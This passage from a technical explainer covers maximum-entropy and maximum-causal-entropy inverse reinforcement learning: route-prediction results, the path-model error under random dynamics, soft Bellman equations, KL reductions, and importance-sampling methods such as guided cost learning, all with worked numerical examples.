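| Action-based, most likely route | 77.30% | 50.37% | −7.91 |
| Action-based, lowest-cost route | 77.74% | 50.75% | – |
| Maximum entropy | 78.79% | 52.98% | −6.85 |

The maximum-entropy model did best on every measure, and the paper reports the differences as significant at the 1% level. In route prediction, it led the action-based model by only about one percentage point of distance matched and two points of closely matched trips. The difference is clearer in the last column, which is also the one related to KL divergence. The drivers' entropy lowers both models' scores equally, so the gap of 1.06 nats estimates how much lower the maximum-entropy model's forward KL is.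 This corresponds to making a typical route about 2.9 times as likely. Neither model's actual divergence from the drivers is known, because the drivers' entropy is unknown.

Two details make this figure less certain. Limiting the model to reasonably good routes raises the probability of each of those routes, which could account for part of the gap. The paper also describes the column's data inconsistently, as training routes in the text and as withheld routes in the table caption.

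Ziebart and colleagues converted the learned weights to seconds by fixing interstate driving at 65 miles per hour, to get a time penalty for each type of road and turn. They also found a fixed penalty of 1.4 seconds per road segment, which counts against routes made up of many short streets.

Snoswell and colleagues repeated the route-prediction experiment with public data from 442 taxis in Porto, Portugal. The road network had 292,604 segments, and 19,359 routes remained after filtering. They had found that the algorithm published in 2008 only approximates the model's feature expectations, which the original authors confirmed to them, and they wrote an exact replacement. The exact version predicted routes better than always choosing the shortest one. The 2008 algorithm did much worse than the shortest route, with feature errors about three orders of magnitude larger, as did a model with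 random weights. The Pittsburgh study had avoided some of the difficulty by restricting the set of routes. The Porto result therefore counts against the published algorithm, not the maximum-entropy model, which gave the best predictions once its gradient was exact.

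## Random dynamics and causal entropy (2010 to 2026)

On the road networks in the taxi studies, a given turn always leads to the same road. In many other problems an action has several possible outcomes, so a trajectory depends on chance as well as choice. Suppose an agent chooses once between a safe action, which leads to a state with reward 0, and a risky action, which leads with equal probability to a state with reward +2 or one with reward −4. The risky action's average reward is −1, so an agent seeking high reward should usually choose the safe one.

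### The 2008 approximation

In 2008, Ziebart and colleagues handled random dynamics by supposing that chance fixes the result of every action in advance. Let $o$ be one such list of results. Given $o$, the problem is deterministic, and the exponential model applies with its own partition function $Z(\theta,o)$. Averaging over the lists gives

$$p(\tau)=\sum_{o\,\ni\,\tau}P(o)\,\frac{e^{R_\theta(\tau)}}{Z(\theta,o)},$$

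where the sum covers the lists that are compatible with $\tau$. The example has two lists. If the risky action is going to pay +2, the model takes it with probability $e^2/(1+e^2)=0.881$, and if it is going to pay −4, with probability 0.018. The average is 0.449. This is how an agent would behave if it knew the result before choosing.

The sum over lists is usually intractable. The researchers therefore assumed that randomness has a limited effect on behaviour and that $Z(\theta,o)$ is the same for every $o$. This gives the path model:

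$$p_{\text{path}}(\tau)=\frac{1}{Z(\theta)}\,\rho_0(s_0)\prod_t P(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)\;e^{R_\theta(\tau)}.$$

The assumption is far from true in the example, because $Z(\theta,o)$ is 8.39 for one list and 1.02 for the other. The path model gives the safe trajectory a weight of 1, the good outcome a weight of $0.5e^2=3.695$, and the bad outcome a weight of $0.5e^{-4}=0.009$. These add up to $Z=4.704$, so $\log Z=1.55$. The model puts 79% of its probability on the risky action, and nearly all of that on the good outcome.

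No agent could produce this distribution. The good outcome follows the risky action half the time, so its probability cannot exceed 0.5 under any policy, yet the path model gives it 0.785. Gleave and Toyer explain the error by moving the transition probabilities into the exponent, where they act as a penalty. A probability of one half subtracts log 2, or 0.693, so the good outcome is worth 2 − 0.693 = 1.307, compared with 0 for playing safe. The model thus treats a chance outcome as something the agent can choose by accepting a penalty. In their own example, a shortcut reaches the goal half the time and otherwise ends in a state with reward −100. The path model can still favour the shortcut over a slower, certain route, because the trajectory that ends in the bad state contributes almost nothing to $Z$.

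The error also distorts the rewards that a learner infers. Suppose the learner models the reward as $\theta$ times the payoff, and the expert takes the risky action with probability 0.269, which is the soft-optimal behaviour for $\theta=1$. The path model with the highest likelihood has $\theta=0.05$, so the learner would conclude that the expert barely cares about the payoff. In that model, the expert takes the risky action 49% of the time, and the action has a 58% chance of paying off.

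The algorithm printed in the 2008 paper fails in a different way on this problem. It computes action probabilities from the path model but uses the real transition probabilities to predict how often the agent visits each state. With those action probabilities, no value of $\theta$ brings the probability of the risky action below 49%, so the predicted average payoff is always lower than the expert's, and every gradient step raises $\theta$. Once $\theta$ passes 0.12, raising it makes the risky action more likely, so the gap between the predicted and expert payoffs grows and $\theta$ increases without limit.

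### Causal entropy

Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey (2010), in *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, replaced the approximation with a model in which future states cannot influence earlier actions. They used the causally conditioned probability of the actions given the states, a concept from the information theory of channels with feedback:

$$P(a\,\|\,s)=\prod_t P(a_t\mid s_{0:t},a_{0:t-1}).$$

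With ordinary conditioning, the probability of each action can depend on the whole sequence of states, including future ones. An agent following such a distribution could avoid the risky action except when it was about to yield +2. Causal conditioning prevents this by letting each action depend only on what has already happened.

The causal entropy is the expected value of $-\log P(a\,\|\,s)$. When the policy depends only on the current state and time step, it is

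$$H_c(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[-\sum_t\log\pi_t(a_t\mid s_t)\Big].$$

Gleave and Toyer use the chain rule to show that, for a fixed start, the entropy of the whole trajectory is the causal entropy plus the entropy of the transitions. Osa and colleagues call the transition term bonus entropy, because an agent can collect it by seeking out unpredictable parts of the environment. In the example, the coin toss gives the risky action a bonus of 0.693. An agent that faced the real odds but maximised reward plus trajectory entropy would value the risky action at −1 + 0.693 = −0.307 and take it 42% of the time.

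| Model | Risky action | Good outcome | Bad outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Path model | 0.787 | 0.785 | 0.002 |
| Average over results fixed in advance | 0.449 | 0.440 | 0.009 |
| Real odds, trajectory entropy | 0.424 | 0.212 | 0.212 |
| Causal model | 0.269 | 0.134 | 0.134 |

The 2010 method chooses the policy with the highest causal entropy among those that match the expert's feature expectations in the real dynamics. The paper also extends the game-theoretic argument for maximum entropy by showing that this policy minimises the worst-case expected logarithmic loss for a predictor that sees each state only as it arrives. Ziebart and colleagues point out that maximising ordinary conditional entropy and then averaging over future states gives no such guarantee. *The Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy for Estimating Interacting Processes* (Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey, 2013) presents the principle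 more generally, as a way to estimate an unknown process from its interactions with a known one. In inverse reinforcement learning, the policy is the unknown process and the dynamics are the known one.

Whether the optimisation problem is convex depends on the choice of variables, which is why papers seem to disagree about it. The 2010 paper calls it convex because it treats the whole product $P(a\,\|\,s)$ as the variable, and feature expectations are linear in that product. Gleave and Toyer call it non-convex because they treat each $\pi_t(a\mid s)$ as a separate variable, and a trajectory's probability contains a product of several of them. The constraints are also linear in occupancy measures, which record how often a policy visits each state and action.

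*Task-Guided IRL in POMDPs that Scales* (2023) cites a result that maximising trajectory entropy is non-convex even when the agent observes the state, and contrasts this with maximising causal entropy. In a finite-horizon problem, this contrast also seems to depend on the choice of optimisation variables. The transition entropy is linear in the occupancy measure, so adding it to the causal entropy to get the trajectory entropy does not make the problem non-convex in that variable.

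### The soft Bellman equations

As in the deterministic case, the Lagrange multipliers for the feature constraints become reward weights. For fixed weights, the learner can find the policy with the highest expected reward plus causal entropy by working backwards from the last step. At that step, the best action distribution in state $s$ maximises $\sum_a\pi(a)\,[r_\theta(s,a)-\log\pi(a)]$. This is the same maximisation that defined the log-partition, applied to single actions instead of whole trajectories. The maximum is $\log\sum_a e^{r_\theta(s,a)}$, and the best probabilities are proportional to $e^{r_\theta(s,a)}$.

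One step earlier the problem is the same, except that each action's reward now includes the expected value of the next state. Repeating the argument gives the soft Bellman equations, with $V_T=0$:

$$Q_t(s,a)=r_\theta(s,a)+\mathbb{E}_{s'}[V_{t+1}(s')],$$

$$V_t(s)=\log\sum_a e^{Q_t(s,a)},\qquad \pi_t(a\mid s)=e^{Q_t(s,a)-V_t(s)}.$$

Here $V_t$ is the soft value, and $\pi_t$ is the soft-optimal policy. These equations replace the maximum over actions in the ordinary Bellman equations with the logarithm of a sum of exponentials. In the example, $Q$ is 0 for the safe action and −1 for the risky one. The soft value is therefore $\log(1+e^{-1})=0.31$, and the agent takes the risky action with probability $e^{-1}/(1+e^{-1})$, or 27%.

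The path model has a similar recursion:

$$\log Z_t(s,a)=r_\theta(s,a)+\log\mathbb{E}_{s'}\big[e^{\log Z_{t+1}(s')}\big].$$

The causal model averages the values of the possible next states, whereas the path model averages their exponentials and then takes the logarithm. Averaging exponentials gives more weight to the best outcome, so the path model values the risky action at 1.31 instead of −1. When each action has only one possible next state, both calculations give the same number. Mai, Chan and Jaillet (2019) likewise note in *Generalized Maximum Causal Entropy for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that the 2008 and 2010 models are identical when the dynamics are deterministic.

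To fit the weights, the learner solves the soft Bellman equations, computes the resulting policy's feature expectations under the real dynamics, and adjusts $\theta$ by the difference between the expert's feature expectations and its own. In the example, the learner starts at $\theta=0$ with an average payoff of −0.5. The expert's average is higher, at −0.269, so $\theta$ rises. This time a higher $\theta$ makes the risky action less likely, and the two averages are equal at $\theta=1$.

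Ziebart and colleagues tested the 2010 method on a simulated helicopter with random disturbances. They generated five demonstrations of hovering, each 100 time steps long, by adding noise to the actions of an optimal controller. They compared their method with maximum margin planning, which did poorly because no cost function makes such flawed demonstrations optimal. The controller optimal under the causal model's cost function had a lower true cost than the demonstrations. The experiment supports modelling experts as imperfect, but it does not measure the benefit of causal entropy itself because it did not include the 2008 approximation.

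### Forward KL with a soft value

The causal model $p_\theta$ is the trajectory distribution that the soft-optimal policy produces in the real dynamics. The expert acts in the same dynamics, so the transition probabilities cancel in the forward KL:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p_E\,\|\,p_\theta)=-H_c(\pi_E)-\mathbb{E}_{p_E}\Big[\sum_t\big(Q_t(s_t,a_t)-V_t(s_t)\big)\Big].$$

By the soft Bellman equations, each term in the sum is $r_\theta(s_t,a_t)+\mathbb{E}[V_{t+1}(s_{t+1})\mid s_t,a_t]-V_t(s_t)$. Since the expert's transitions follow the real dynamics, the expected next value has the same average over the expert's trajectories as the value of the state that actually comes next. Each $V_{t+1}$ therefore cancels against the same term in the following step, and only the first soft value remains:

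$$\mathrm{KL}(p_E\,\|\,p_\theta)=-H_c(\pi_E)-\mathbb{E}_{p_E}[R_\theta(\tau)]+\mathbb{E}_{\rho_0}[V_0(s_0)].$$

Using causal entropy makes the reduction work for random dynamics. The expert's causal entropy is a constant, and the soft value at the start replaces $\log Z$. For example, suppose an expert takes the risky action 10% of the time, with a causal entropy of 0.325 and an average reward of −0.1. If the soft value at the start is 0.313, the forward KL is −0.325 + 0.1 + 0.313 = 0.088, which equals the divergence between a 10% and a 27% chance of taking the risky action.

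The same calculation for the path model leaves $\log Z$ where the soft value was. So for any policy $\pi$,

$$\mathrm{KL}(p_\pi\,\|\,p_{\text{path}})=\mathrm{KL}(p_\pi\,\|\,p_\theta)+\Big(\log Z(\theta)-\mathbb{E}_{\rho_0}[V_0(s_0)]\Big).$$

The bracket does not depend on $\pi$, and the term before it is zero when $\pi$ is the soft-optimal policy. The causal model therefore has the smallest reverse KL to the path model of any distribution an agent can produce, and the bracket is that minimum. In the example it is 1.55 − 0.31 = 1.24.

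The gap also explains why fitting the path model gave such a small weight. Fitting it to an expert who acts in the real dynamics minimises the causal model's forward KL plus the gap, and the gap depends on $\theta$. At the true weight of 1, the forward KL is zero but the gap is 1.24. At $\theta=0.05$, the forward KL is 0.100 and the gap is only 0.006. The fit therefore favours weights that make luck unimportant, even though they describe the expert's choices less well.

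If the possible next states after an action have similar soft values, the two models' valuations of that action differ by about half the variance of those values. This makes the 2008 assumption that randomness has a limited effect on behaviour more precise. The gap depends on how much the outcomes differ in value, not on how unpredictable they are. For instance, if no feature records traffic jams and a jam changes nothing about the rest of the trip, the gap is zero however often the bridge jams.

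Random starting states create the same problem, even when every transition is deterministic. Suppose half of all mornings are icy, and an icy morning is worth 1 less than a dry one whatever the driver does. The path model assigns dry mornings a probability of 73%, as though the driver could choose the weather. Its log-partition is also 0.12 higher than the average soft value. Gleave and Toyer's proof that the two models coincide therefore requires a fixed starting state as well as deterministic transitions. Normalising separately for each starting state fixes the problem, because the model then describes only what happens after the start.

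Anahtarci, Kariksiz and Saldi (2024), in *Maximum Causal Entropy IRL in Mean-Field Games and GNEP Framework*, found that several papers give the path model's formula as the solution to the causal entropy problem. Their correction replaces the reward in the exponent with $Q_t$, but the exponent must be $Q_t-V_t$, as in the policy formula they give just before. Without $V_t$, the formula counts later rewards more than once. A single normalising constant cannot absorb $V_t$, because it depends on the state.

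### A sum of per-step divergences

Because the transition probabilities cancel, the forward KL is also a sum over time steps:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p_E\,\|\,p_\theta)=\sum_t\mathbb{E}_{s_t\sim\pi_E}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_E(\cdot\mid s_t)\,\big\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid s_t)\big)\Big].$$

Each term compares the expert's action probabilities with the model's in the states the expert visits. A state the expert reaches in one episode out of a hundred has a weight of 0.01, and a state the expert never reaches has zero weight.

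Minimising this sum means maximising the average of $\sum_t\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)$, which is also the objective of behavioural cloning. Cloning can search any class of policies, such as those a neural network can represent, while maximum-causal-entropy learning searches only the policies that are soft-optimal for some reward in the reward class. It therefore needs the dynamics to compute the policy each reward induces, whereas cloning can ignore them. The restriction also links behaviour in different states, because the same reward determines the policy in all of them.

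*Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, by Andreas Schlaginhaufen and Maryam Kamgarpour, interprets the same quantity as the amount by which the expert's reward plus entropy falls short of the best attainable. The expert who takes the risk 10% of the time obtains −0.1 + 0.325 = 0.225, and the best possible is 0.313. The difference, 0.088, equals the forward KL.

This equality requires entropy to have the same weight relative to reward in every state. Mai and colleagues relax that condition because the standard model gives equally good routes equal probability even when two of them share most of their length. They argue that travellers would treat two nearly identical routes as one, which supports the uneven split that the 2008 paper criticised in action-based models.

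Mai and colleagues' generalised model learns a separate entropy weight $\mu(s)$ for each state, and they report that it recovered rewards and trajectories better than the standard model on taxi and grid-world data. With unequal weights, the expert's shortfall is a sum of per-step divergences, each multiplied by $\mu(s_t)$, so it no longer equals the trajectory KL. They fit the model by maximum likelihood, which still minimises the unweighted KL.

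### Discounting and infinite horizons

Many applications discount later rewards by a factor $\gamma<1$. Entropy then needs the same discount, and the soft Bellman equation becomes $Q(s,a)=r_\theta(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V(s')]$. The cancellation of soft values still works if step $t$ has weight $\gamma^t$, which gives

$$\sum_t\gamma^t\,\mathbb{E}_{s_t\sim\pi_E}\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi_E\,\|\,\pi_\theta)\big]=-H_\gamma(\pi_E)-\mathbb{E}_{p_E}\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t r_\theta(s_t,a_t)\Big]+\mathbb{E}_{\rho_0}[V_0(s_0)],$$

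where $H_\gamma$ is the discounted causal entropy. The learner still minimises a sum of divergences, but later mistakes count for less, so the sum is no longer the KL between two distributions over trajectories.

To keep the connection with maximum likelihood, Gleave and Toyer define a discounted likelihood that raises each action probability to the power $\gamma^t$:

$$p_{\theta,\gamma}(\tau)=\rho_0(s_0)\prod_t\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)^{\gamma^t}\,P(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t).$$

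Maximising the average logarithm of this product gives the right gradient, but as they point out, the product is not a probability distribution. Suppose $\gamma=0.9$ and the policy chooses evenly between two actions at the second step. Each factor of 0.5 becomes $0.5^{0.9}=0.536$, and the two sum to 1.072. With probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the sum is 1.035. The total depends on the policy and therefore on $\theta$, so dividing by it would change the objective.

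*Diffusion-Augmented Markov Decision Processes for Maximum Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes two ways to extend a finite-horizon result to the discounted case. One weights the reward and entropy of step $t$ by $\gamma^t$, as in the sum above. The other treats $1-\gamma$ as the probability that an episode ends after each step, so the probability of reaching step $t$ is $\gamma^t$.

Under the stopping interpretation, the discounted sum in inverse reinforcement learning is again exactly a forward KL, now between distributions over trajectories of random length. But this interpretation also makes the dynamics random, even in a deterministic environment, because the agent does not know when the episode will end. The path model and the causal model of the stopping process therefore differ, and only the causal model leads to the usual discounted equations.

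Infinite horizons cause another difficulty. Anahtarci and colleagues regard a maximum-likelihood formulation as infeasible because the probability of an infinite sequence of actions is a product of infinitely many factors below one. They instead maximise discounted causal entropy over policies, and use occupancy measures to make the problem convex. The discounted sum of log-probabilities can still be finite, so the objective remains usable without a trajectory likelihood. Gleave and Toyer add that the soft Bellman equations have a unique solution over an infinite horizon whenever $\gamma<1$.

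Anahtarci and colleagues apply the method to mean-field games, in which each agent responds to the average behaviour of a very large population. In a simple model of malware spread, healthy agents did nothing with probability 0.61 at equilibrium, and the fitted policy gave 0.609. They attribute this close match to their choice of features, which almost determined the policy, and warn that other features could lead to very different behaviour.

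*Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games with Average Reward* (2026) avoids discounting by using the average causal entropy per step over an infinite horizon. The corresponding objective is the trajectory KL divided by the number of steps, so it can still be read literally as a KL rate, even if the total divergence is infinite.

### Min-max and likelihood fitting on finite data

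The repaired reduction assumes that the demonstrations follow the real transition probabilities, which is true of the expert distribution but usually not of a finite sample. Gleave and Toyer acknowledge this and treat the formula as a reasonable approximation for large datasets. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* works out what this approximation omits.

The paper compares two ways of fitting a reward. Maximum likelihood minimises the average of $-\sum_t\log\pi_r(a_t\mid s_t)$ over the demonstrations, where $\pi_r$ is the soft-optimal policy for reward $r$. The min-max method minimises $J^*(r)$ minus the average reward of the demonstrations, where $J^*(r)=\mathbb{E}_{\rho_0}[V_0(s_0)]$ is the soft value averaged over starting states. For any single trajectory, the two losses satisfy

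$$-\sum_t\log\pi_r(a_t\mid s_t)=J^*(r)-R(\tau)+\sum_t\delta_t,$$

$$\delta_t=V_{t+1}(s_{t+1})-\mathbb{E}[V_{t+1}(s_{t+1})\mid s_t,a_t].$$

The transition noise $\delta_t$ measures how much better or worse the next state is than expected. The sum includes a similar term for the starting state. In the example, if the agent takes the risk and gets +2, the noise is 2 − (−1) = 3 and the right-hand side is 0.313 − 2 + 3 = 1.313. If the agent gets −4, the noise is −3 and the right-hand side is 0.313 + 4 − 3, again 1.313. The likelihood loss depends only on the choice, while the min-max loss is −1.687 if the agent gets +2 and 4.313 if it gets −4.

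Theorem 3.1 of the paper follows from this decomposition. The noise averages to zero over the true expert distribution, so the two methods are equivalent at the population level. If the starting state and transitions are deterministic, the noise is zero on every trajectory, so the methods are also equivalent on any finite sample. With random dynamics and finite data, the average noise is generally not zero, and it changes with the reward. The theorem holds for any positive weight $\beta$ on entropy, and the min-max loss is $\beta$ times the likelihood loss wherever the two methods are equivalent.

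The difference can be large in small samples. Suppose the expert takes the risky action three times in ten demonstrations, and the learner again models the reward as $\theta$ times the payoff. Maximum likelihood sets $e^{-\theta}=3/7$, which gives $\theta=0.85$ regardless of the observed payoffs. If two of the three risks pay off, the expert's average payoff is 0, but every policy that sometimes takes the risk has a negative expected payoff, so the min-max weight grows without limit. If only one pays off, the average is −0.6 and the min-max weight is −0.41, which implies that the expert prefers lower payoffs.

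Ziebart and colleagues mentioned this problem in a footnote in 2008. They suggested improving the estimated feature expectations by running the fitted policy in the known dynamics, which reduces the effect of chance, but warned that the resulting likelihood was not convex. The 2010 paper states that gradient methods converge to the maximum-likelihood weights because the problem is convex. With random dynamics, this holds for the population objective, or for a sample whose transition frequencies match the true ones. In general, gradient methods that use sample feature averages converge to the min-max solution instead.

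Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that the min-max loss is always convex in the reward, because $J^*(r)$ is the maximum of affine functions of $r$, one for each policy. They also construct a two-step problem in which the likelihood loss is not convex. The agent starts in state $x$. Action $a$ leads to state $y$ with certainty, and action $b$ leads to $x$ or $y$ with equal probability. At the second step, action $a$ earns a reward of $\theta_x$ in state $x$ and $\theta_y$ in state $y$. All other rewards are 0. The data consist of one trajectory, in which the agent chooses $b$, moves to $y$ and then chooses $a$. The paper reports the likelihood losses for three rewards, and the other two columns follow from the decomposition.

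| $(\theta_x,\theta_y)$ | Min-max loss | Transition noise | Likelihood loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 4) | 0.346 | 0.946 | 1.292 |
| (−1, 3), the midpoint | 0.275 | 1.368 | 1.643 |
| (−4, 2) | 0.426 | 1.054 | 1.480 |

The likelihood loss is higher at the midpoint than at both ends. This violates quasiconvexity, a weaker condition than convexity, so the loss is not convex either. The min-max loss is lower at the midpoint, so the transition noise must cause the violation.

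This example shows that convexity can fail, but not how often. With more demonstrations, the average noise for any given reward tends to zero, and the likelihood loss approaches a convex function. If only the starting states are random and all later transitions are deterministic, the likelihood loss equals the min-max loss computed with the sampled starting states, so it remains convex. In other cases, the learner has to choose between the min-max loss, which is convex but sensitive to chance outcomes in the demonstrations, and the likelihood loss, which avoids that sensitivity but may be hard to optimise. The paper also derives convergence rates for the min-max method, but leaves open whether any algorithm can be both tractable and statistically optimal when the dynamics are random.

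### Rewards that are log-policies

The second part of Theorem 3.1 gives a class of rewards for which the two methods agree on any data, even with random dynamics. These rewards have the form $r_t(s,a)=\log p_t(a\mid s)$, where $p$ is any policy with bounded log-probabilities. At the last step, the soft value is $\log\sum_a p(a\mid s)=\log 1=0$. The next state therefore adds nothing to $Q$ one step earlier, so the soft value is zero there too, and the same holds at every earlier step. The soft-optimal policy for this reward is therefore $p$. Since every state has the same soft value, the transition noise is zero on every trajectory.

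In the example, a policy that takes the risk 30% of the time corresponds to a reward of log 0.3 (−1.204) for the risky action and log 0.7 (−0.357) for the safe one. These rewards are assigned to actions, not payoffs, so the fit is the same whether the risky action wins two times in three or one time in three.

Behavioural cloning is therefore a special case of min-max inverse reinforcement learning, in which the reward class contains the logarithm of every policy available to the cloner. It also follows that any policy with bounded log-probabilities is soft-optimal for some reward. A small forward KL is thus weak evidence that the expert was pursuing a goal if the reward class includes these log-policy rewards. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour call such rewards myopic, because the agent can maximise them without considering what happens next. If the risky action began to yield +2 every time,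 an agent with the log-policy reward would still take it only 30% of the time.

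## Estimating the log-partition by sampling and adversarial training (2011 to 2020)

On a road map, a learner can compute log Z or the soft value exactly by working backwards through every state. This requires a complete list of states and the probability of every transition, and neither is usually available for a robot arm. The simulated arm in one test of guided cost learning, a method described below, has a 26-dimensional state, so a grid with ten values per dimension would have $10^{26}$ cells. In real tasks, an arm also handles objects whose weight and friction the learner does not know, so the transition probabilities are unknown too.

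Sampling replaces the full sum with an average over trajectories that the learner collects by acting. Let $q$ be the trajectory distribution of the policy that collects them, the sampler. With deterministic dynamics,

$$Z(\theta)=\sum_\tau e^{R_\theta(\tau)}=\sum_\tau q(\tau)\,\frac{e^{R_\theta(\tau)}}{q(\tau)}=\mathbb{E}_q\!\left[\frac{e^{R_\theta(\tau)}}{q(\tau)}\right].$$

Importance sampling estimates $Z$ by averaging the weight $w(\tau)=e^{R_\theta(\tau)}/q(\tau)$ over sampled trajectories. Dividing by $q(\tau)$ corrects for how often the sampler produces each trajectory.

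### Relative-entropy inverse reinforcement learning

Boularias, Kober and Peters (2011), in *Relative Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, showed how to fit a reward this way without knowing the transition probabilities. Their model is $p_\theta(\tau)\propto Q(\tau)\,e^{\theta\cdot f(\tau)}$, where the base measure $Q$ is the trajectory distribution of a baseline policy. They fitted it by maximum likelihood with Dudík and Schapire's penalty on the weights. They set each feature's tolerance from the number of demonstrations, the horizon and the feature's range, using Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds the error of a sample average.

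The gradient requires the model's feature averages. Write $D(\tau)$ for the product of transition probabilities along a trajectory, $U(\tau)$ for the baseline policy's action probabilities and $\pi(\tau)$ for those of the policy that collects the samples. The model gives the trajectory a weight of $D\,U\,e^{\theta\cdot f}$, and the sampler produces it with probability $D\,\pi$. The unknown factor $D$ cancels in the ratio, which leaves

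$$w(\tau)=\frac{U(\tau)}{\pi(\tau)}\,e^{\theta\cdot f(\tau)},\qquad \mathbb{E}_{p_\theta}[f]\approx\frac{\sum_j w(\tau_j)f(\tau_j)}{\sum_j w(\tau_j)}.$$

The learner has to act in the environment, but it never needs a model of it.

The path model is still optimistic about chance after the cancellation. In the choice between a safe action and a risky one with a reward of +2 or −4, suppose a sampler picks each action half the time. Leaving out the constant factor $U$, the weights are 2 for the safe action, 14.78 for the good outcome and 0.04 for the bad one. Their average over the sampler's draws is 4.704, whose logarithm is 1.55. This is the path model's log-partition, whereas the soft value is 0.31.

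Boularias and colleagues compared their sampling method with a model-based version of maximum-entropy learning, which first estimated the dynamics from the same samples. On a simulated racetrack with 5,100 states, both methods learned nearly optimal driving from ten demonstrations. The racetrack was an easy case for the model-based method, which knew the possible next states and had to estimate only how often an action succeeds. On a 50 × 50 grid where actions failed 30% of the time and each episode began in a random cell, the estimated dynamics were inaccurate, and the model-based method did not learn the high reward of the goal. The sampling method recovered a reward similar to the expert's from ten sampled trajectories. The sampling method also learned to swing a ball into a cup from ten recordings of human players, and its policy succeeded 100% of the time after 1,000 sampled trajectories.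 The features made this task somewhat easier, because one of them recorded whether the ball was in the cup.

### Variance and bias

The survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) states that the sampler must give every trajectory a positive probability for the average weight to be unbiased. An unbiased estimate can still be poor. In the three-route example, with the fitted toll weight of −0.693 and $Z=2$, suppose the sampler takes the free route A on only 1% of trips and splits the rest evenly between B and C. Route A then has a weight of 100, and the toll routes have weights of 1.01. About 90% of ten-sample batches miss A and give an estimate of 1.01. When A appears once, the estimate is 10.9. The estimates average 2 over many batches, but almost none of them is near 2.

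The likelihood contains log Z, and taking the logarithm of the estimate $\hat Z$ adds a bias. The logarithm is concave, so by Jensen's inequality the average of $\log\hat Z$ is at most log Z. If the sampler chooses the three routes with equal probability, the average is too low by 0.057 with one sample, 0.030 with two and about 0.006 with ten. With the sampler that neglects A, the average is still only 0.24 with ten samples, while log Z is 0.69.

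Both problems disappear if $q=p_\theta$, because every weight then equals $Z$ and one sample gives $Z$ exactly. But the learner cannot compute $p_\theta$, which also changes with every update of the reward.

### The sampler gap

The single-sample bias has an exact form. With deterministic dynamics, $\log p_\theta(\tau)=R_\theta(\tau)-\log Z(\theta)$, so

$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p_\theta)=-H(q)-\mathbb{E}_q[R_\theta(\tau)]+\log Z(\theta).$$

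Rearranging gives $\mathbb{E}_q[R_\theta]+H(q)=\log Z(\theta)-\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p_\theta)$. The left-hand side is the average of $\log w$, and it is also the quantity that reaches log Z when a policy maximises reward plus entropy. A learner that uses its current sampler in place of the best one therefore computes

$$\underbrace{-\mathbb{E}_{p_E}[R_\theta]+\mathbb{E}_q[R_\theta]+H(q)}_{\text{loss with sampler }q}=\underbrace{-\mathbb{E}_{p_E}[R_\theta]+\log Z(\theta)}_{\text{true loss}}-\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p_\theta).$$

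The true loss is the forward KL plus the expert's entropy. An imperfect sampler always makes the loss too low, because the shortfall is itself a KL divergence, which is never negative. On the three routes with a uniform sampler, the true loss at the fitted weight is 0.347 + 0.693 = 1.040, and the sampler's loss is 0.347 − 0.462 + 1.099 = 0.983. The gap of 0.057 is the KL divergence from the uniform distribution to the fitted model.

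This gap matters because it depends on $\theta$. If the sampler stays uniform while the reward changes, its loss is $\theta/6+\log 3$, which is linear in $\theta$ and falls without limit as $\theta$ becomes more negative.

| Toll weight $\theta$ | Sampler's loss minus the expert's entropy | Gap | Forward KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.405 | 0 | 0.405 |
| −0.693 | 0.290 | 0.057 | 0.347 |
| −2 | 0.072 | 0.474 | 0.546 |
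| −3 | −0.095 | 0.996 | 0.902 |

From −0.693 onwards, every reduction in the loss makes the fit worse. At −3 the estimated divergence is negative, which a true divergence cannot be. The learner can lower its loss by choosing a reward whose log-partition its sampler estimates poorly, so a falling loss does not show that the forward KL is falling.

For random dynamics, the same identity holds with causal entropy in place of $H(q)$ and the soft value in place of $\log Z$. The number of samples averaged inside the logarithm affects which model the learner fits. If the sampler in the risky-action example is soft-optimal, the average of $\log w$ equals the soft value, 0.31. As the batch grows, the estimate approaches the logarithm of the average weight, which is again 1.55. More samples therefore reduce the bias in estimating the path model's log-partition, but they also move the estimate away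 from the causal model's soft value.

### Guided cost learning

Earlier samplers were fixed. Some were uniform, and others stayed close to the demonstrations. Finn, Levine and Abbeel (2016), in *Guided Cost Learning*, trained the sampler alongside the reward, which in their method is a neural network. (They write in terms of cost, which is negative reward.) Each iteration has four steps:

1. Run the current controller on the robot and record the trajectories.
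2. Add them to all the trajectories from earlier iterations.
3. Update the reward by gradient descent on the importance-sampled loss.
4. Improve the controller's expected reward plus entropy under the new reward, using linear models of the dynamics fitted to the latest trajectories. A limit on the KL divergence between the old and new controllers keeps each change small.

The fourth step moves the sampler towards $p_\theta$, the sampling distribution for which importance sampling works best. Unlike the 2008 algorithm, which solves a full reinforcement learning problem at every gradient step, the method never solves one for an intermediate reward.

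The stored trajectories come from many controllers, so the weights use the average density across those controllers. *Learning Deep Mean Field Games for Modeling Large Population Behavior* (2017), which applies maximum-entropy learning to crowds, includes a proof that this kind of pooled estimate of $Z$ is unbiased.

Finn and colleagues report that with small batches the loss could fall without limit, and often did, unless each batch also contained demonstrations. In the three-route example, a uniform sampler draws no free route in a batch of five about 13% of the time. Then $\log\hat Z$ is $\theta+\log 3$ and the loss is $0.5\,\theta+\log 3$, so the learner can lower the loss without limit by penalising tolls more heavily. Adding a demonstration of route A puts a term in $\hat Z$ that does not shrink with $\theta$, and the loss has a minimum again. The density of the demonstrations is unknown,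 so the researchers approximated it by fitting a Gaussian to them.

They tested these choices on a simulated point mass whose true trajectory distribution was known. With exact weights for the demonstrations, the KL divergence between the learned and true distributions was 230.66, summed over 100 time steps. With estimated weights it was 272.71. The paper describes the first result as very close, though it averages 2.3 nats per step. Without importance weights, the learner found the right average path but greatly overestimated the variance, and without the entropy term the sampler collapsed to a single path.

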